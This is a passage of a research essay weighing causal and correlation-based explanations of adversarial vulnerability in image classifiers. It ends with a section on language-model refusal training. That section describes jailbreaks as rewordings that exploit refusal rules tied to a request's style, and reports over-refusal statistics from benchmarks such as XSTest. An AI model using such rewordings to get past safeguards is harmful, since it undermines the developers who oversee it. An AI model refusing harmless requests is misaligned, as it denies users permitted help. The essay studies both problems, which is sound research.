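where MCC is the average correlation between the true variables and the recovered ones, and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the map. Halving the violation cuts the possible error to a quarter. If $\Theta$ is large, the bound falls below zero and has no force. The method also involves an optimisation that is difficult in practice. It doesn't cover finite samples or causes that are only roughly independent, and it again requires a connected set of hidden values.

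A local isometry doesn't guarantee protection against attacks. It ensures that a small step along the surface of possible images corresponds to an equally small change in the causes, but an attacker can leave the surface. Rolling up a sheet of paper preserves small distances along the sheet, yet it can bring points from opposite ends close together on neighbouring layers. If those points belong to different classes, the argument about the halfway image applies.

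### Guarantees for bounded shifts

Sola and colleagues come closest to deriving a robustness guarantee from identifiability. They first train an autoencoder whose representation should match the true hidden variables up to a linear transformation and a constant. They then fit a linear prediction on top, using data from a reference environment and several others in which interventions have shifted the variables. The loss is

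$$R_0 + \gamma\,(\bar R - R_0)$$

where $R_0$ is the squared error in the reference environment and $\bar R$ is the average over all environments. The weight $\gamma$ sets how strong a future shift the model should withstand. Suppose, for example, that the training shifts affect one variable and have an average squared size of 1. With $\gamma = 4$, the guarantee covers new shifts with an average squared size of up to 4, which is twice as strong in typical size. Under further assumptions about the noise, no other predictor has a smaller worst-case error over these shifts.

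This guarantee covers shifts of the whole distribution, up to a finite limit, rather than perturbations chosen for each image. The shift must be independent of the noise in the data, and the limit applies only to its average square. A change that moves 1% of cases by 20 units and leaves the rest alone is therefore within the limit of 4.

The guarantee is also only as reliable as the learned representation. Sola and colleagues justify the first step with theorems about piecewise linear and polynomial maps, both of which Buchholz and Schölkopf found to be fragile. In a simulation with a polynomial map, their method performed well even when the test data violated the assumption about the noise. This is encouraging, but the simulation had only two hidden variables. Extending the guarantee to pixels would require a bound on how far a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can move the learned representation,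 including for images that no natural process would produce. None of the identifiability results discussed here, including the theorem by Sola and colleagues, provides that bound, so none proves robustness to norm-bounded attacks.

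## What causes an image's label

The causal accounts of adversarial vulnerability disagree about how an image and its label are connected. In the table below, $X$ is the image and $Y$ the label. $C$ is the content in CausalAdv's graph, but a hidden pattern, such as a faint texture, in CiiV's. (Strictly, $Y$ in CiiV's graph is the network's prediction.)

| Account | Arrows | If someone edits the image, does $Y$ change? | If someone changes $Y$, does the image change? |
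|---|---|---|---|
| Anticausal prediction, deep CAMA | $Y \to X$ | No | Yes |
| CausalAdv | $X \leftarrow C \to Y$ | No | No |
| CiiV | $X \to Y$ and $X \leftarrow C \to Y$ | Yes | No |

The choice of arrow affects what the right answer is for an attacked image, and also which features count as spurious.

### One digit, three graphs

Schölkopf and colleagues argue that a person's intention to write a 7 causes the hand movements that produce the image. In that sense the label causes the image. This is literally true if an experimenter gives the writer a list of digits and keeps the list as the labels. If the writer chooses the digits and notes down each one, the intention causes both the image and the label. If a stranger labels the finished digits by reading them, the image causes the label.

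All three procedures can produce the same data. In the earlier example where 1s and 7s are equally common, two thirds of the ambiguous strokes are 1s on the experimenter's list. A stranger who calls these strokes 1s two thirds of the time, and reads all other digits correctly, produces the same mix of images and labels.

The procedures give different results once someone intervenes. If someone redraws a clear 7 as the ambiguous stroke before the stranger sees it, the list still has a 7, but the stranger will probably say 1. The results also differ if 7s become four times as common. Only a third of the ambiguous strokes are then 1s according to the list, while a stranger who goes by shape alone still says 1 two thirds of the time. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) argues more generally that if labels cause images, there may be no single predictor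 that is best everywhere, because classes may be more common in some places than in others.

### Labels that people read off images

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a paper about predictors that stay valid across environments, ends with a dialogue between two fictional students. One argues that image classification is usually causal, because the network predicts annotations that people made by looking at the pixels. Datasets often use several annotators per image to make the label nearly deterministic. If annotators work the same way everywhere, the relation between image and label is stable, which would help explain why ordinary training works so well. The other student points out an exception, an X-ray labeled with the result of a biopsy on the same patient.

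In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) propose that an image causes its annotation if digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the annotation. A doctor who judges a skin lesion "suspicious" from a photograph might have judged an edited photograph differently, but a biopsy would have given the same result. The same photograph can therefore be used in a causal task, predicting the doctor's judgement, or an anticausal one, predicting the biopsy result. Radiology reports are harder to classify, because the radiologist may also have relied on blood tests.

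Castro and colleagues also note that a network trained on hand-drawn tumour outlines learns to imitate how people drew them rather than to predict the true anatomy. If two hospitals follow different rules for outlining, the same scan gets different labels, and the only remedy may be to relabel some of the data. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes such labelling differences as less common than differences in scanners or patients, at least for outlining tasks.

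*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) argues that images do not cause their labels, because if they did, the learned mapping from image to label should be stable, yet attackers easily fool it. It proposes instead that hidden causes produce both the image and the label. This argument confuses the annotators' mapping with the network's. Annotators can be perfectly consistent while a network trained on their labels learns a different mapping that happens to agree with theirs on ordinary images.

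The proposed graph also implies that once we know the hidden causes, the image gives no further information about the label. This is true when writers label their own digits, but not when a stranger labels them from the image alone. If a smudge makes an intended 7 look like a 1, the stranger will label it a 1.

The same paper mentions that unlabelled images often improve image classifiers. This seems to favour the view that labels cause images, but it could also happen if annotators assigned every label by looking at the images, because people's categories tend to follow the natural groupings of things, and unlabelled images reveal those groupings.

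If predicting the labels people assign by looking at photographs is a causal task, it is a counterexample to Schölkopf's hypothesis that causal tasks should be harder to attack.

### When annotators' cues become causes

The annotator can be written into the structural causal model as a mechanism:

$$Y := A(X, U_A)$$

Here $A$ is the annotator's way of reading an image, and $U_A$ is everything else that affects the answer, such as a lapse of attention. Any feature of the image that can change the answer is now a cause of the label. Suppose annotators call a white speck on water a boat, but would call the same speck in the sky a bird. The water is then a cause of the label "boat", and a network that relies on the water uses the same cue as the annotators.

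This also undermines CausalAdv's explanation, which depends on a correlation between style and label once the image is known. In the earlier example with two coins, seeing the image 1 and then learning that the style was 0 showed that the label was 1. Now suppose that the label comes from an annotator who sees only the number 1 and guesses. Finding out the style tells us nothing about the guess:

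$$P(Y=1 \mid X=1, S=0) = P(Y=1 \mid X=1) = \tfrac12$$

For any unattacked image, the correlation between style and label given the image also disappears if the annotator sees exactly what the network sees and style affects the label only through the image. CausalAdv therefore requires labels that depend on content in some way other than through the annotator looking at the image.

If annotation causes the label, "causal" features are roughly the ones people respond to. The causal account then amounts to the claim that networks fail because they rely on predictive patterns that people ignore. Ilyas and colleagues make much the same claim, without a causal graph, when they call adversarial examples a human phenomenon.

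### How ImageNet got its labels

Real datasets can be messier than these graphs. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) describe how ImageNet's creators chose classes from WordNet and typed their names into search engines. The search term became the label of every image it returned. Annotators then saw a grid of candidate images for one class and selected those that contained it, without knowing the other classes. An image stayed in the dataset if enough annotators selected it.

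By Castro and colleagues' test, the image didn't cause the label here, because the search term had already fixed the label. Editing a photograph before the vote could only have changed whether it entered the dataset. This selection depends on both image and label, which makes it a collider, so looking only at the selected images can create a correlation between the two. If annotators accepted doubtful boats on water but rejected doubtful boats on land, boats and water would be more strongly correlated in ImageNet than in the world.

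Tsipras and colleagues relabelled 10,000 ImageNet validation images, ten from each class. They collected possible labels from ImageNet and the predictions of ten networks, then asked annotators about each label separately. New annotators then saw the most plausible labels together and chose one for each object and one for the main object.

Annotators' answers depended heavily on how they were asked. When they judged labels one at a time, they selected another label at least as often as ImageNet's for nearly 40% of the images. They often accepted several labels for a single object, but far fewer when they had to choose among them. Even then, their choice of main object matched ImageNet's label for only about 80% of the images.

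More than a fifth of the images (2,156) contained objects from several classes. In 650 of these, most annotators chose a main object other than the one in ImageNet's label. Networks still predicted ImageNet's label for such images much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. For example, images in the class "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, often show a more prominent military uniform. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that networks learn that uniforms are common in pickelhaube images, while pickelhauben are rare in uniform images. This pattern reflects how the dataset was created, and people don't rely on it when asked to name the main object.

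Later relabelling efforts also found large differences. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new human labels for the validation set and found that the original labels were no longer the best predictors of the new ones. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), seven trained annotators reviewed all 50,000 validation images. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, and found several classes in 33.3% of the images and none in 3.8%. Earlier estimates of the share with several classes ranged from 11.0% to 21.6%, and Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to first asking for every visible object.

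They later dropped that instruction. Annotators had been labelling objects a few dozen pixels wide, which they could recognise only from the surroundings, so the labels depended on how carefully each person looked. This is fairly direct evidence that backgrounds can cause labels, but it doesn't show how often they do. Measuring that would require changing the backgrounds and asking annotators to label the images again.

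The annotators also saw predictions from neural networks, which Volkov and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced the annotators' choices. If so, a pattern that only a network can detect could still affect the label by changing the prediction the annotator sees.

### Perturbations that influence people

If a label is someone's judgement, even a small perturbation that changes the judgement is a cause of the label. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used models adapted to resemble the first stages of human vision to build perturbations that fool many different vision models. They then showed the perturbed images to people for a limited time, and the perturbations influenced how people classified the images.

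The result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary attacks. Elsayed and colleagues chose perturbations that transfer strongly between models, whereas many attacks target a single network. Their viewers also had little time, while annotators can usually look as long as they like. The best evidence on unhurried viewing is still the study by Bartoldson and colleagues. Its raters sometimes made the same wrong choice as the network, but its perturbations were probably easier to see than most.

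A perturbation may also influence individual annotators but barely affect the final label. Suppose it lowers the chance that an annotator correctly says "dog" from 99% to 97%. If five annotators vote independently, the majority is still right 99.97% of the time, compared with 99.999% before. The perturbation is strictly a cause of the label, but its effect is far too small to explain why a network changes its answer almost every time.

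### Defining content without the annotator's habits

Defenders of the causal account can reply that content could be defined by the object in the scene, and was never meant to include whatever annotators happen to use. Castro and colleagues do something similar when they add a variable for the patient's true anatomy, which the scan measures imperfectly. Volkov and colleagues corrected one label to match the animal in the photograph, a sidewinder that had been labelled "Saharan horned viper". The two snakes look almost identical to non-experts, so Volkov and colleagues confirmed the species by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

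On this definition, an adversarial perturbation is clearly non-causal, because editing a file can't change which animal stood in front of the camera. But the same is true of every other edit, even painting a cat over the dog, so the definition doesn't explain what is special about small perturbations. It also requires facts about the scene that most datasets lack. Some classes don't correspond to separate kinds of object, such as ImageNet's classes for laptops and notebook computers. Volkov and colleagues also had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun, and inspecting the toy couldn't settle that.

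Another option is an idealised annotator with plenty of time, good training and clear rules. Such an annotator wouldn't make hurried mistakes, so a perturbation that only sways people at a glance would be non-causal. A perturbation that makes a careful reader see a different digit would be causal, which fits the examples of altered digits better than the scene definition does.

It is hard to decide how ideal the annotator should be. In the earlier example with cats and dogs, the best classifier combined an obvious measurement with a faint one. An annotator who could read pixel values exactly, and wanted to be right as often as possible, would also use both, so the attack would fool the annotator as well as the network. To keep the faint measurement out of the content, we have to give the annotator ordinary human eyesight, but then content again depends on what people can see.

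The remaining option is to list the manipulations that shouldn't change the label, as deep CAMA's definition of a valid attack does. The list depends on the kind of label as well as the image. For example, mirroring a brain scan doesn't change the diagnosis, but it changes the correct outline of the tumour. If the list includes every pixel change up to 8/255, adversarial perturbations within that limit are non-causal by definition. That definition would be wrong for the small share of images that lose their content under such an attack. For the rest, calling a perturbation non-causal means that the classifier should ignore it, but doesn't explain why the network learned to respond to it.

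## Whether the causal account predicts anything more

If "style" just means whatever a small perturbation can change, the causal account can never disagree with the correlation-based one. It makes predictions of its own only if something other than an attack determines which features are style, such as knowledge of how the images came about. Backgrounds and surface textures are the usual candidates, and they lead to four predictions:

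1. Training that reduces a network's reliance on style should make it more robust to small perturbations.
2. Adversarial training should reduce reliance on backgrounds and textures.
3. Methods that look for features that stay predictive across environments should resist attacks, because they are meant to discard style.
4. Successful perturbations should change features that an independent test identifies as non-causal.

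On the correlation-based account, a feature's usefulness and robustness matter but its causal role doesn't, so it agrees with the causal account about style that is easy to disturb. The two accounts differ about style that is hard to disturb, such as a meadow, and about content that is easy to disturb, such as faint fur.

### Shape, texture and stylised training images

In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that ImageNet networks recognise objects mainly by texture, while people rely on shape. They tested this with *cue-conflict* images, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Either "cat" or "elephant" counts as correct for that image, and a network's shape bias is the share of its correct answers that match the shape. People average 0.96. Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on stylised images, in which an artistic filter replaces each photograph's texture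 with an unrelated one. This training comes close to an intervention on style, and it made the networks more robust to some common distortions.

Shape bias doesn't seem to help much against attacks. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in how they were trained. A network trained on stylised images had a shape bias of 0.81, compared with 0.21 for the baseline. But among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias had no significant correlation with accuracy under PGD attacks, and the most robust networks were all adversarially trained.

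PGD often reduces ordinary networks to nearly zero, which could leave too little variation to reveal a correlation. However, Gavrikov and Keuper did find a moderate one in the same group of networks, between accuracy under PGD and *low-frequency bias*. This is the share of its accuracy that a network keeps when a filter removes all fine detail from the images. The stylised network scored 0.56 on this measure, slightly below the baseline's 0.63, so learning to use shape had not taught it to rely on coarse patterns. (Sharp outlines are fine detail too.)

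The correlation-based account explains this better. Attacks on ImageNet networks mainly change fine detail, so a network that can classify images without it should be harder to fool, whether or not the coarse patterns it uses are causal.

A defender of the causal account could reply that texture is often content. ImageNet has about 150 species of four-legged animals, and their coats help distinguish them. This would explain why ordinary accuracy fell steadily as shape bias rose across the 48 networks. But if texture is content, stylised training doesn't test the first prediction.

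Some evidence also supports the prediction. *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation* (2023) uses a diffusion model to generate extra training images across domains, collections of images that differ in style, such as photographs and sketches. Networks trained this way were more robust to FGSM and PGD in a new domain than networks trained with ordinary augmentation or with Mixup, which blends pairs of images. But the correlation-based account can explain the gain equally well, because the generated images may add new examples of content as well as new styles, and more varied data could make a network less dependent on any one faint pattern.

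### Adversarial training makes networks prefer shape

*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of three architectures. The adversarially trained versions classified cue-conflict images by shape about 67% of the time, compared with about 25% for the ordinary ones.

They then removed one kind of cue at a time. Cutting a photograph into a grid and shuffling the pieces destroys the shape but keeps most of the texture. Stylised images, black-and-white images and silhouettes do roughly the opposite. The table shows each network's accuracy on the altered images, first for the ordinary version and then for the adversarially trained one. It includes only images that both versions classified correctly before they were altered.

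| Test images | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pieces | 34.6%, 16.9% | 49.7%, 31.2% | 58.0%, 34.5% |
| Stylised | 6.3%, 9.1% | 13.7%, 12.5% | 10.7%, 15.6% |
| Black and white | 20.1%, 35.3% | 43.5%, 44.6% | 17.0%, 53.9% |
| Silhouettes | 7.7%, 9.3% | 10.2%, 24.1% | 4.0%, 22.3% |

The adversarially trained networks did much worse without shape and usually better without texture. Chen and colleagues describe the advantage without texture as consistent, but GoogLeNet on stylised images is the exception.

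This confirms the texture half of the second prediction, but the correlation-based account predicts the same result. Fine texture consists of small differences between neighbouring pixels, which a small perturbation can overwrite, while an outline is harder to erase. Adversarial training made the filters in AlexNet and GoogLeNet much smoother, and AlexNet's first layer then blocked most pixel-level noise, which fits this explanation. But ResNet-50's filters became slightly less smooth on average, so smoothing can't be the whole mechanism. Individual units tended to respond to simpler patterns, such as colours and textures, instead of objects, and they didn't become shape detectors.

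More shape bias isn't always better, even among adversarially trained networks. Gavrikov and Keuper found that accuracy under PGD was highest at a shape bias of about 0.5 and fell on either side.

### Adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds

The evidence on backgrounds separates the accounts more clearly. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training can make a network rely more on spurious features, and they begin with a linear model. Some of its input features are *core*, meaning that the outcome depends on them, and the others are *spurious*, meaning that they correlate with the core features but add no information once those are known. All features are normally distributed. If $\theta$ lists the model's weights, its average squared error under attack is

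$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

where $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the error without an attack, $c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi}$ and $c_2 = 1 - c_1^2$. The attacker's influence comes entirely from the term $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, whose form depends on the attacker's limit. A limit on Euclidean length makes $\|\theta\|_q$ the Euclidean length of the weights, while a limit on each entry makes it the sum of their absolute values.

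A small example shows why this matters. Suppose that a spurious feature is almost a copy of a core feature. A model that puts a weight of 1 on the core feature lets the attacker shift its output by $\epsilon$ under either limit. If the model puts a weight of ½ on each feature instead, its predictions barely change, but the attack does:

- **Limit on Euclidean length.** The attacker has to divide the perturbation between the two features, and the largest shift falls to $\sqrt{\tfrac14+\tfrac14}\,\epsilon \approx 0.71\epsilon$. Adversarial training therefore rewards the use of the spurious feature.
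- **Limit on each entry.** The attacker can change both features by the full $\epsilon$, so the shift is still $\tfrac12\epsilon + \tfrac12\epsilon = \epsilon$ and the model gains nothing.
- **Limit on each entry, with a larger spurious feature.** If the spurious feature's values are three times as large, a weight of ⅓ on it alone gives almost the same predictions, and the attacker can shift the output by only $\epsilon/3$. Adversarial training again rewards the spurious feature, as in the earlier two-entry example, where style had a much larger scale than content.

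Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern when they minimised the formula for a model with two core and three spurious features. The formula depends on how the features correlate, how well they predict the outcome and what the attacker may do. The correlation-based account uses the same factors, and the formula contains no causal information.

They then tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, half trained with a limit on the Euclidean length of the adversarial change and half with a limit on the change to each pixel. One test pasted objects onto backgrounds from either another image of the same class or an image of a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two measures how much a network relies on the background. Nine of the ten networks trained with the Euclidean limit showed a larger difference than ordinary networks, but only five of the ten trained with the per-pixel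 limit did. In their most extreme example, random backgrounds lowered an adversarially trained ResNet-50's accuracy by 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version.

The results were similar on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In 95% of its training images, the background matches the kind of bird. Breaking this link hurt all ten Euclidean networks and six of the ten per-pixel networks more than it hurt the ordinary ones. All the networks lost about the same proportion of their accuracy on blurred or noisy ImageNet photographs, but the adversarially trained ones lost more on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual places and positions. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation, so this result is less specific to backgrounds.

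The half of the second prediction about backgrounds therefore appears to be wrong for Euclidean limits. For per-pixel limits, which most of the causal defences use, the results are split almost evenly. Luo and colleagues observed that inverse adversarial training shifts attention towards the background, which at least suggests that robust training doesn't reliably remove this kind of style.

The correlation-based account does better here because it allows training to favour any feature that is hard to disturb. Its more detailed explanation is less well supported, because on one dataset, Salient ImageNet-1M, networks trained with the per-pixel limit did not become less sensitive to core regions. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that spurious features have a smaller scale in that dataset, but without a separate measurement of scale, the conjecture only adjusts the theory to fit the result.

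Narrowing the causal account to fragile style, as discussed earlier, would make it consistent with these results, but the second prediction would no longer follow from it. Moayeri and colleagues point out that the spurious features that help robustness may not be the ones that earlier researchers blamed for vulnerability.

Other researchers report that adversarial training helps with new environments. In *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) prove that a model robust to input perturbations also does well on new data, and they support this with tests on images and text. They measure the change in the data by Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the images in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. By this measure, slightly noisier photographs are close to the originals, while photographs of cows on beaches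 are far from photographs of cows on grass. Adversarial training can therefore help when images become noisier and hurt when backgrounds change.

### Invariance methods under attack

Domain-generalisation methods train on data from several environments and aim to work in a new one. If they succeed by discarding style, and reliance on style causes adversarial vulnerability, they should be harder to attack. Zou and Liu (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models*, tested this on five datasets, including rotated digits, coloured digits and images of objects in different styles. The perturbation limit was 0.1 for digits and 4/255 for larger images. These are the average accuracies under PGD-20 in environments that the networks had not seen:

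| Training method | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.4% |
| MLDG | 1.2% |
| CDANN | 2.7% |
| VREx | 1.4% |
| RSC | 1.1% |
| Adversarial training | 53.2% |
| Adversarial training with an invariance term (RDANN) | 53.3% |

The four domain-generalisation methods, from MLDG to RSC, work in different ways. VREx, for instance, pushes a network towards equal losses in all its training environments. None gave any real protection, and AutoAttack reduced their accuracy to 0.4% or less in every case Zou and Liu report. Adding an invariance term to adversarial training made almost no difference on average.

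The table doesn't include invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for a representation that lets the same final classifier be the best one in every environment. There is a mathematical reason to doubt that it would do much better. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compare IRM with domain-wise adversarial training, which applies a single perturbation to every image in an environment. For small perturbations, adversarial training adds the first of these penalties to the ordinary loss, and the domain-wise version adds the second:

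$$\epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x \ell\| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \epsilon\,\big\|\mathbb{E}\,\nabla_x \ell\big\|$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one image and the average is over the images in an environment. Xin and colleagues prove that the penalty in the practical version of IRM is the square of a reweighted form of the second expression.

The order of averaging makes a large difference. If an environment has two images with gradients of $+5$ and $-5$, the first penalty is $5\epsilon$ but the second is zero, because the gradients cancel. A network can therefore have a low second penalty and still be highly sensitive to perturbations of every image, and an attacker perturbs each image separately. Even when each environment contains only one image, the IRM penalty corresponds to a perturbation proportional to the image, which makes it slightly brighter or darker and is rarely the most harmful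 change an attacker could make.

Domain-wise training may still help slightly with backgrounds. Xin and colleagues trained networks on images whose backgrounds matched the class and tested them on images with random backgrounds. Domain-wise training reached 72.6% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training.

Invariance seems to help against attacks when the environments are attacks. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (Ibrahim et al., 2023) treats each type of attack as an environment and trains for similar robustness against all of them. It reports that accuracy under an ensemble of attacks rose from 3.4% for the best earlier method to 25.9% on MNIST, and from 16.9% to 23.5% on CIFAR-10. *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* (2021) treats natural and attacked images as two environments, and reports better results under AutoAttack when it combines adversarial training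 with features that are the same in both.

The correlation-based account predicts all of this, because attacks reveal which faint patterns an attacker can reverse and changes of camera or drawing style don't. *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* (2022) also found that generalisation to new domains is sometimes negatively correlated with robustness, under both PGD and AutoAttack.

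The failures of domain-generalisation methods are only modest evidence against the causal account, because a method that doesn't remove style can't show what removing it would do. The 2022 version of Ibrahim and colleagues' paper notes that these methods often fail to beat ordinary training even on the shifts they were designed for, so they may not be removing style.

### What successful perturbations change

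The fourth prediction requires a way to classify features that doesn't depend on the attack. Spatial frequency doesn't provide one, because the grain of a dog's coat is fine detail but still an effect of the dog. Human perception isn't an independent test of causation either, since people miss many effects of content.

Moayeri and colleagues avoided the problem by planting a feature, slightly raising one colour channel in every CIFAR-10 image. For five of the classes, they raised red in most images and green in the rest, and for the other five they did the reverse. The tint is spurious by construction, yet networks were more accurate under attack when it predicted the class more reliably. The difference in accuracy between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images.

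The tint was still correlated with the class in the test images, so a network could gain from using it. The correlation-based account easily explains this gain if the attacker couldn't fully reverse the tint. A causal account can't explain it if it attributes vulnerability to every spurious correlation, but can if it attributes vulnerability only to fragile ones. The experiment measured accuracy and not which features the perturbations changed, so it is only indirect evidence about the fourth prediction.

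### The predictions and the evidence

| Prediction | Evidence | Account it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Less reliance on style gives more robustness | Shape bias is unrelated to PGD accuracy without adversarial training (Gavrikov and Keuper), but images generated across domains help (*Cross Domain Generative Augmentation*) | Correlation-based, weakly |
| Adversarial training reduces reliance on texture | Networks follow shape 67% of the time instead of 25% (Chen and colleagues) | Neither, as both predict it |
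| Adversarial training reduces reliance on backgrounds | Reliance usually rises with a Euclidean limit, and results are mixed with a per-pixel limit (Moayeri and colleagues) | Correlation-based |
| Invariance methods resist attack | 1% to 3% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 53% for adversarial training (Zou and Liu) | Correlation-based, weakly |
| Perturbations change non-causal features | A planted spurious tint raises accuracy under attack (Moayeri and colleagues) | Undecided |

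None of these results favours the causal account over its rival. Most of them can't rule out the causal account either, because photographs aren't labelled to show which features are causal and which are easy to disturb.

### A test with rendered images

Rendered images could vary the two properties separately. Suppose a program draws beetles of two species in front of a wall. The species determines the beetle's outline and can also determine a faint grain on its shell. The wall's colour and its own faint grain depend on the studio. If one studio mostly photographs one species, both wall features become spurious cues.

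The outline indicates the correct species in 90% of images. In each of four training sets, at most one other cue is informative, with 95% reliability, and the rest are random. The attacker can reverse either grain but not the outline or the wall's colour.

| Second cue | Role | Result if style causes vulnerability | Result if fragility causes vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell grain | Content, fragile | Robust | Vulnerable |
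| Wall grain | Style, fragile | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Wall colour | Style, hard to disturb | Vulnerable | Robust |
| None | – | Robust | Robust |

When the usual second cue is more reliable than the outline, the best classifier follows that cue and reaches 95% clean accuracy. Reversing a grain would reduce its accuracy to 0%. The last row is a control. If networks are vulnerable there too, the cause lies in the network or its training rather than in any planted cue. The experimenter could test the fourth prediction by removing the part of each perturbation that changes one cue and checking whether the network's original answer returns.

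Even the narrowed causal account predicts a different result from the correlation-based one in the first row, but the outcome is fairly easy to guess. If the two grains have the same contrast, size and reliability, ordinary training should make a network vulnerable through both, since images and labels alone don't show which one is causal.

Causal knowledge could matter more for choosing a defence. Training on pairs of images of the same beetle in different studios would teach a network to ignore the wall, but the network would still be vulnerable through the shell grain. Adversarial training should make a network ignore both grains and rely on the outline, with 90% accuracy, but it would not teach the network to ignore the wall's colour. If the studios swapped species, a network that relied on that colour would drop from 95% accuracy to 5% without any attack, while the network trained on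 pairs would be unaffected.

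## Content and style in the safety training of language models

The division into content and style also applies to language models that refuse harmful requests. A *refusal* is a response that declines to do what the user asked. Developers train models to refuse during post-training, the stage in which a model that already predicts text learns to follow instructions and safety rules. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to answer a request it should have refused.

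In the terms used for images, the request is the input and refusal is the label. The content is what the request asks for, and the style is its wording, tense, format and language. If most harmful requests in the training data share one style, a model can learn a refusal rule that depends partly on that style. A jailbreak that only rewords a request exploits such a rule. This explanation is easier to test than the one for images, because people can name a writing style and rewrite a request in it, which they can't do with faint pixel patterns.

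### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned the idea that style shouldn't matter into a formal condition. Let $X(z)$ be the text that would have resulted if its style had been $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor $f$ is *counterfactually invariant* to style if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all styles } z, z'$$

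Datasets rarely contain the same request in several styles, so Veitch and colleagues derived conditions that developers can check on ordinary data. The marginal condition requires the predictor's outputs to have the same distribution in every style, while the conditional one requires this only among texts with the same label. Developers can add a penalty for violating either condition during training, but the right choice depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

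Suppose that a classifier refuses all harmful requests and no others, whatever their wording. Both penalties ought to be zero for it, but each of them fails in one of these cases:

- **The label causes the text.** A developer asks writers for equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. They phrase 90% of the harmful ones and 50% of the harmless ones as commands, and the rest as questions. The classifier refuses 64% of the commands but only 17% of the questions, so the marginal penalty punishes it. Within each label, it treats commands and questions alike, so the conditional penalty is zero.
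- **The text causes the label.** Raters label requests from two apps, and half of the requests in each app are harmful. Users of the first app write only commands, and its strict raters mark every harmful request and half of the harmless ones for refusal. Users of the second app write only questions, and its raters mark only the harmful ones. The classifier refuses half of the commands and half of the questions, so the marginal penalty is zero. But among requests marked for refusal, it refuses 67% of the commands and all of the questions, so the conditional penalty punishes it.

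In the second case, the app is a confounder because it affects both the wording and the label. If the correlation came from how someone selected the examples, the conditional penalty could again be right.

Veitch and colleagues tested this on product reviews. In one task, the label was the product's category, so the label caused the text, and the review's sentiment was not supposed to affect the prediction. The conditional penalty made predictions less sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives, while the marginal penalty made them more sensitive. In this case, causal knowledge helps a developer choose a penalty in a way the correlation-based account doesn't, although a developer with enough reworded test examples could also find the better penalty by trying both.

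Meeting either condition doesn't guarantee invariance. If, within each label, rewording turned some refusals into answers and an equal number of answers into refusals, the conditional penalty would stay at zero, even though an attacker needs only to turn refusals into answers.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

Models sometimes refuse a harmless request because it contains an alarming word, as in a question about how to kill a computer process. XSTest, a benchmark that Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, measures this *over-refusal* with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), the safe prompts contain sensitive keywords and have unsafe counterparts, so a model has to judge the intent of a prompt to respond correctly to both.

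Results on the two halves of the benchmark should be considered together, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the unsafe half. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), a model that had learned to give a fixed refusal declined 9.2% of the safe prompts and 76.0% of the unsafe ones, so it made mistakes on both halves. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces a successor to XSTest that has 580 prompts of 12 types and marks the words that may trigger a refusal. A companion benchmark tests multi-turn conversations.

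Over-refusal rates also depend on how researchers count refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that a classifier of harmful content usually gave lower rates than a search for typical refusal phrases, because a refusal is itself safe content. But the phrase search can miss a refusal worded as a polite explanation without the expected phrases. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

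Grammatical form, as well as alarming words, can affect whether a model refuses a request. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) wrote each of 100 harmless requests that sound harmful in eight grammatical forms. Gemma-2 2B, a small open model, refused between 8% and 30% of them, depending on the form. The topics were the same in every form, so the difference came from the wording. The two forms in which the model refused the most harmless requests were also the two in which it most reliably refused harmful ones. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that, in models that accept images, refusals also depend on irrelevant properties of an attached picture.

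### Safety training that depends on wording

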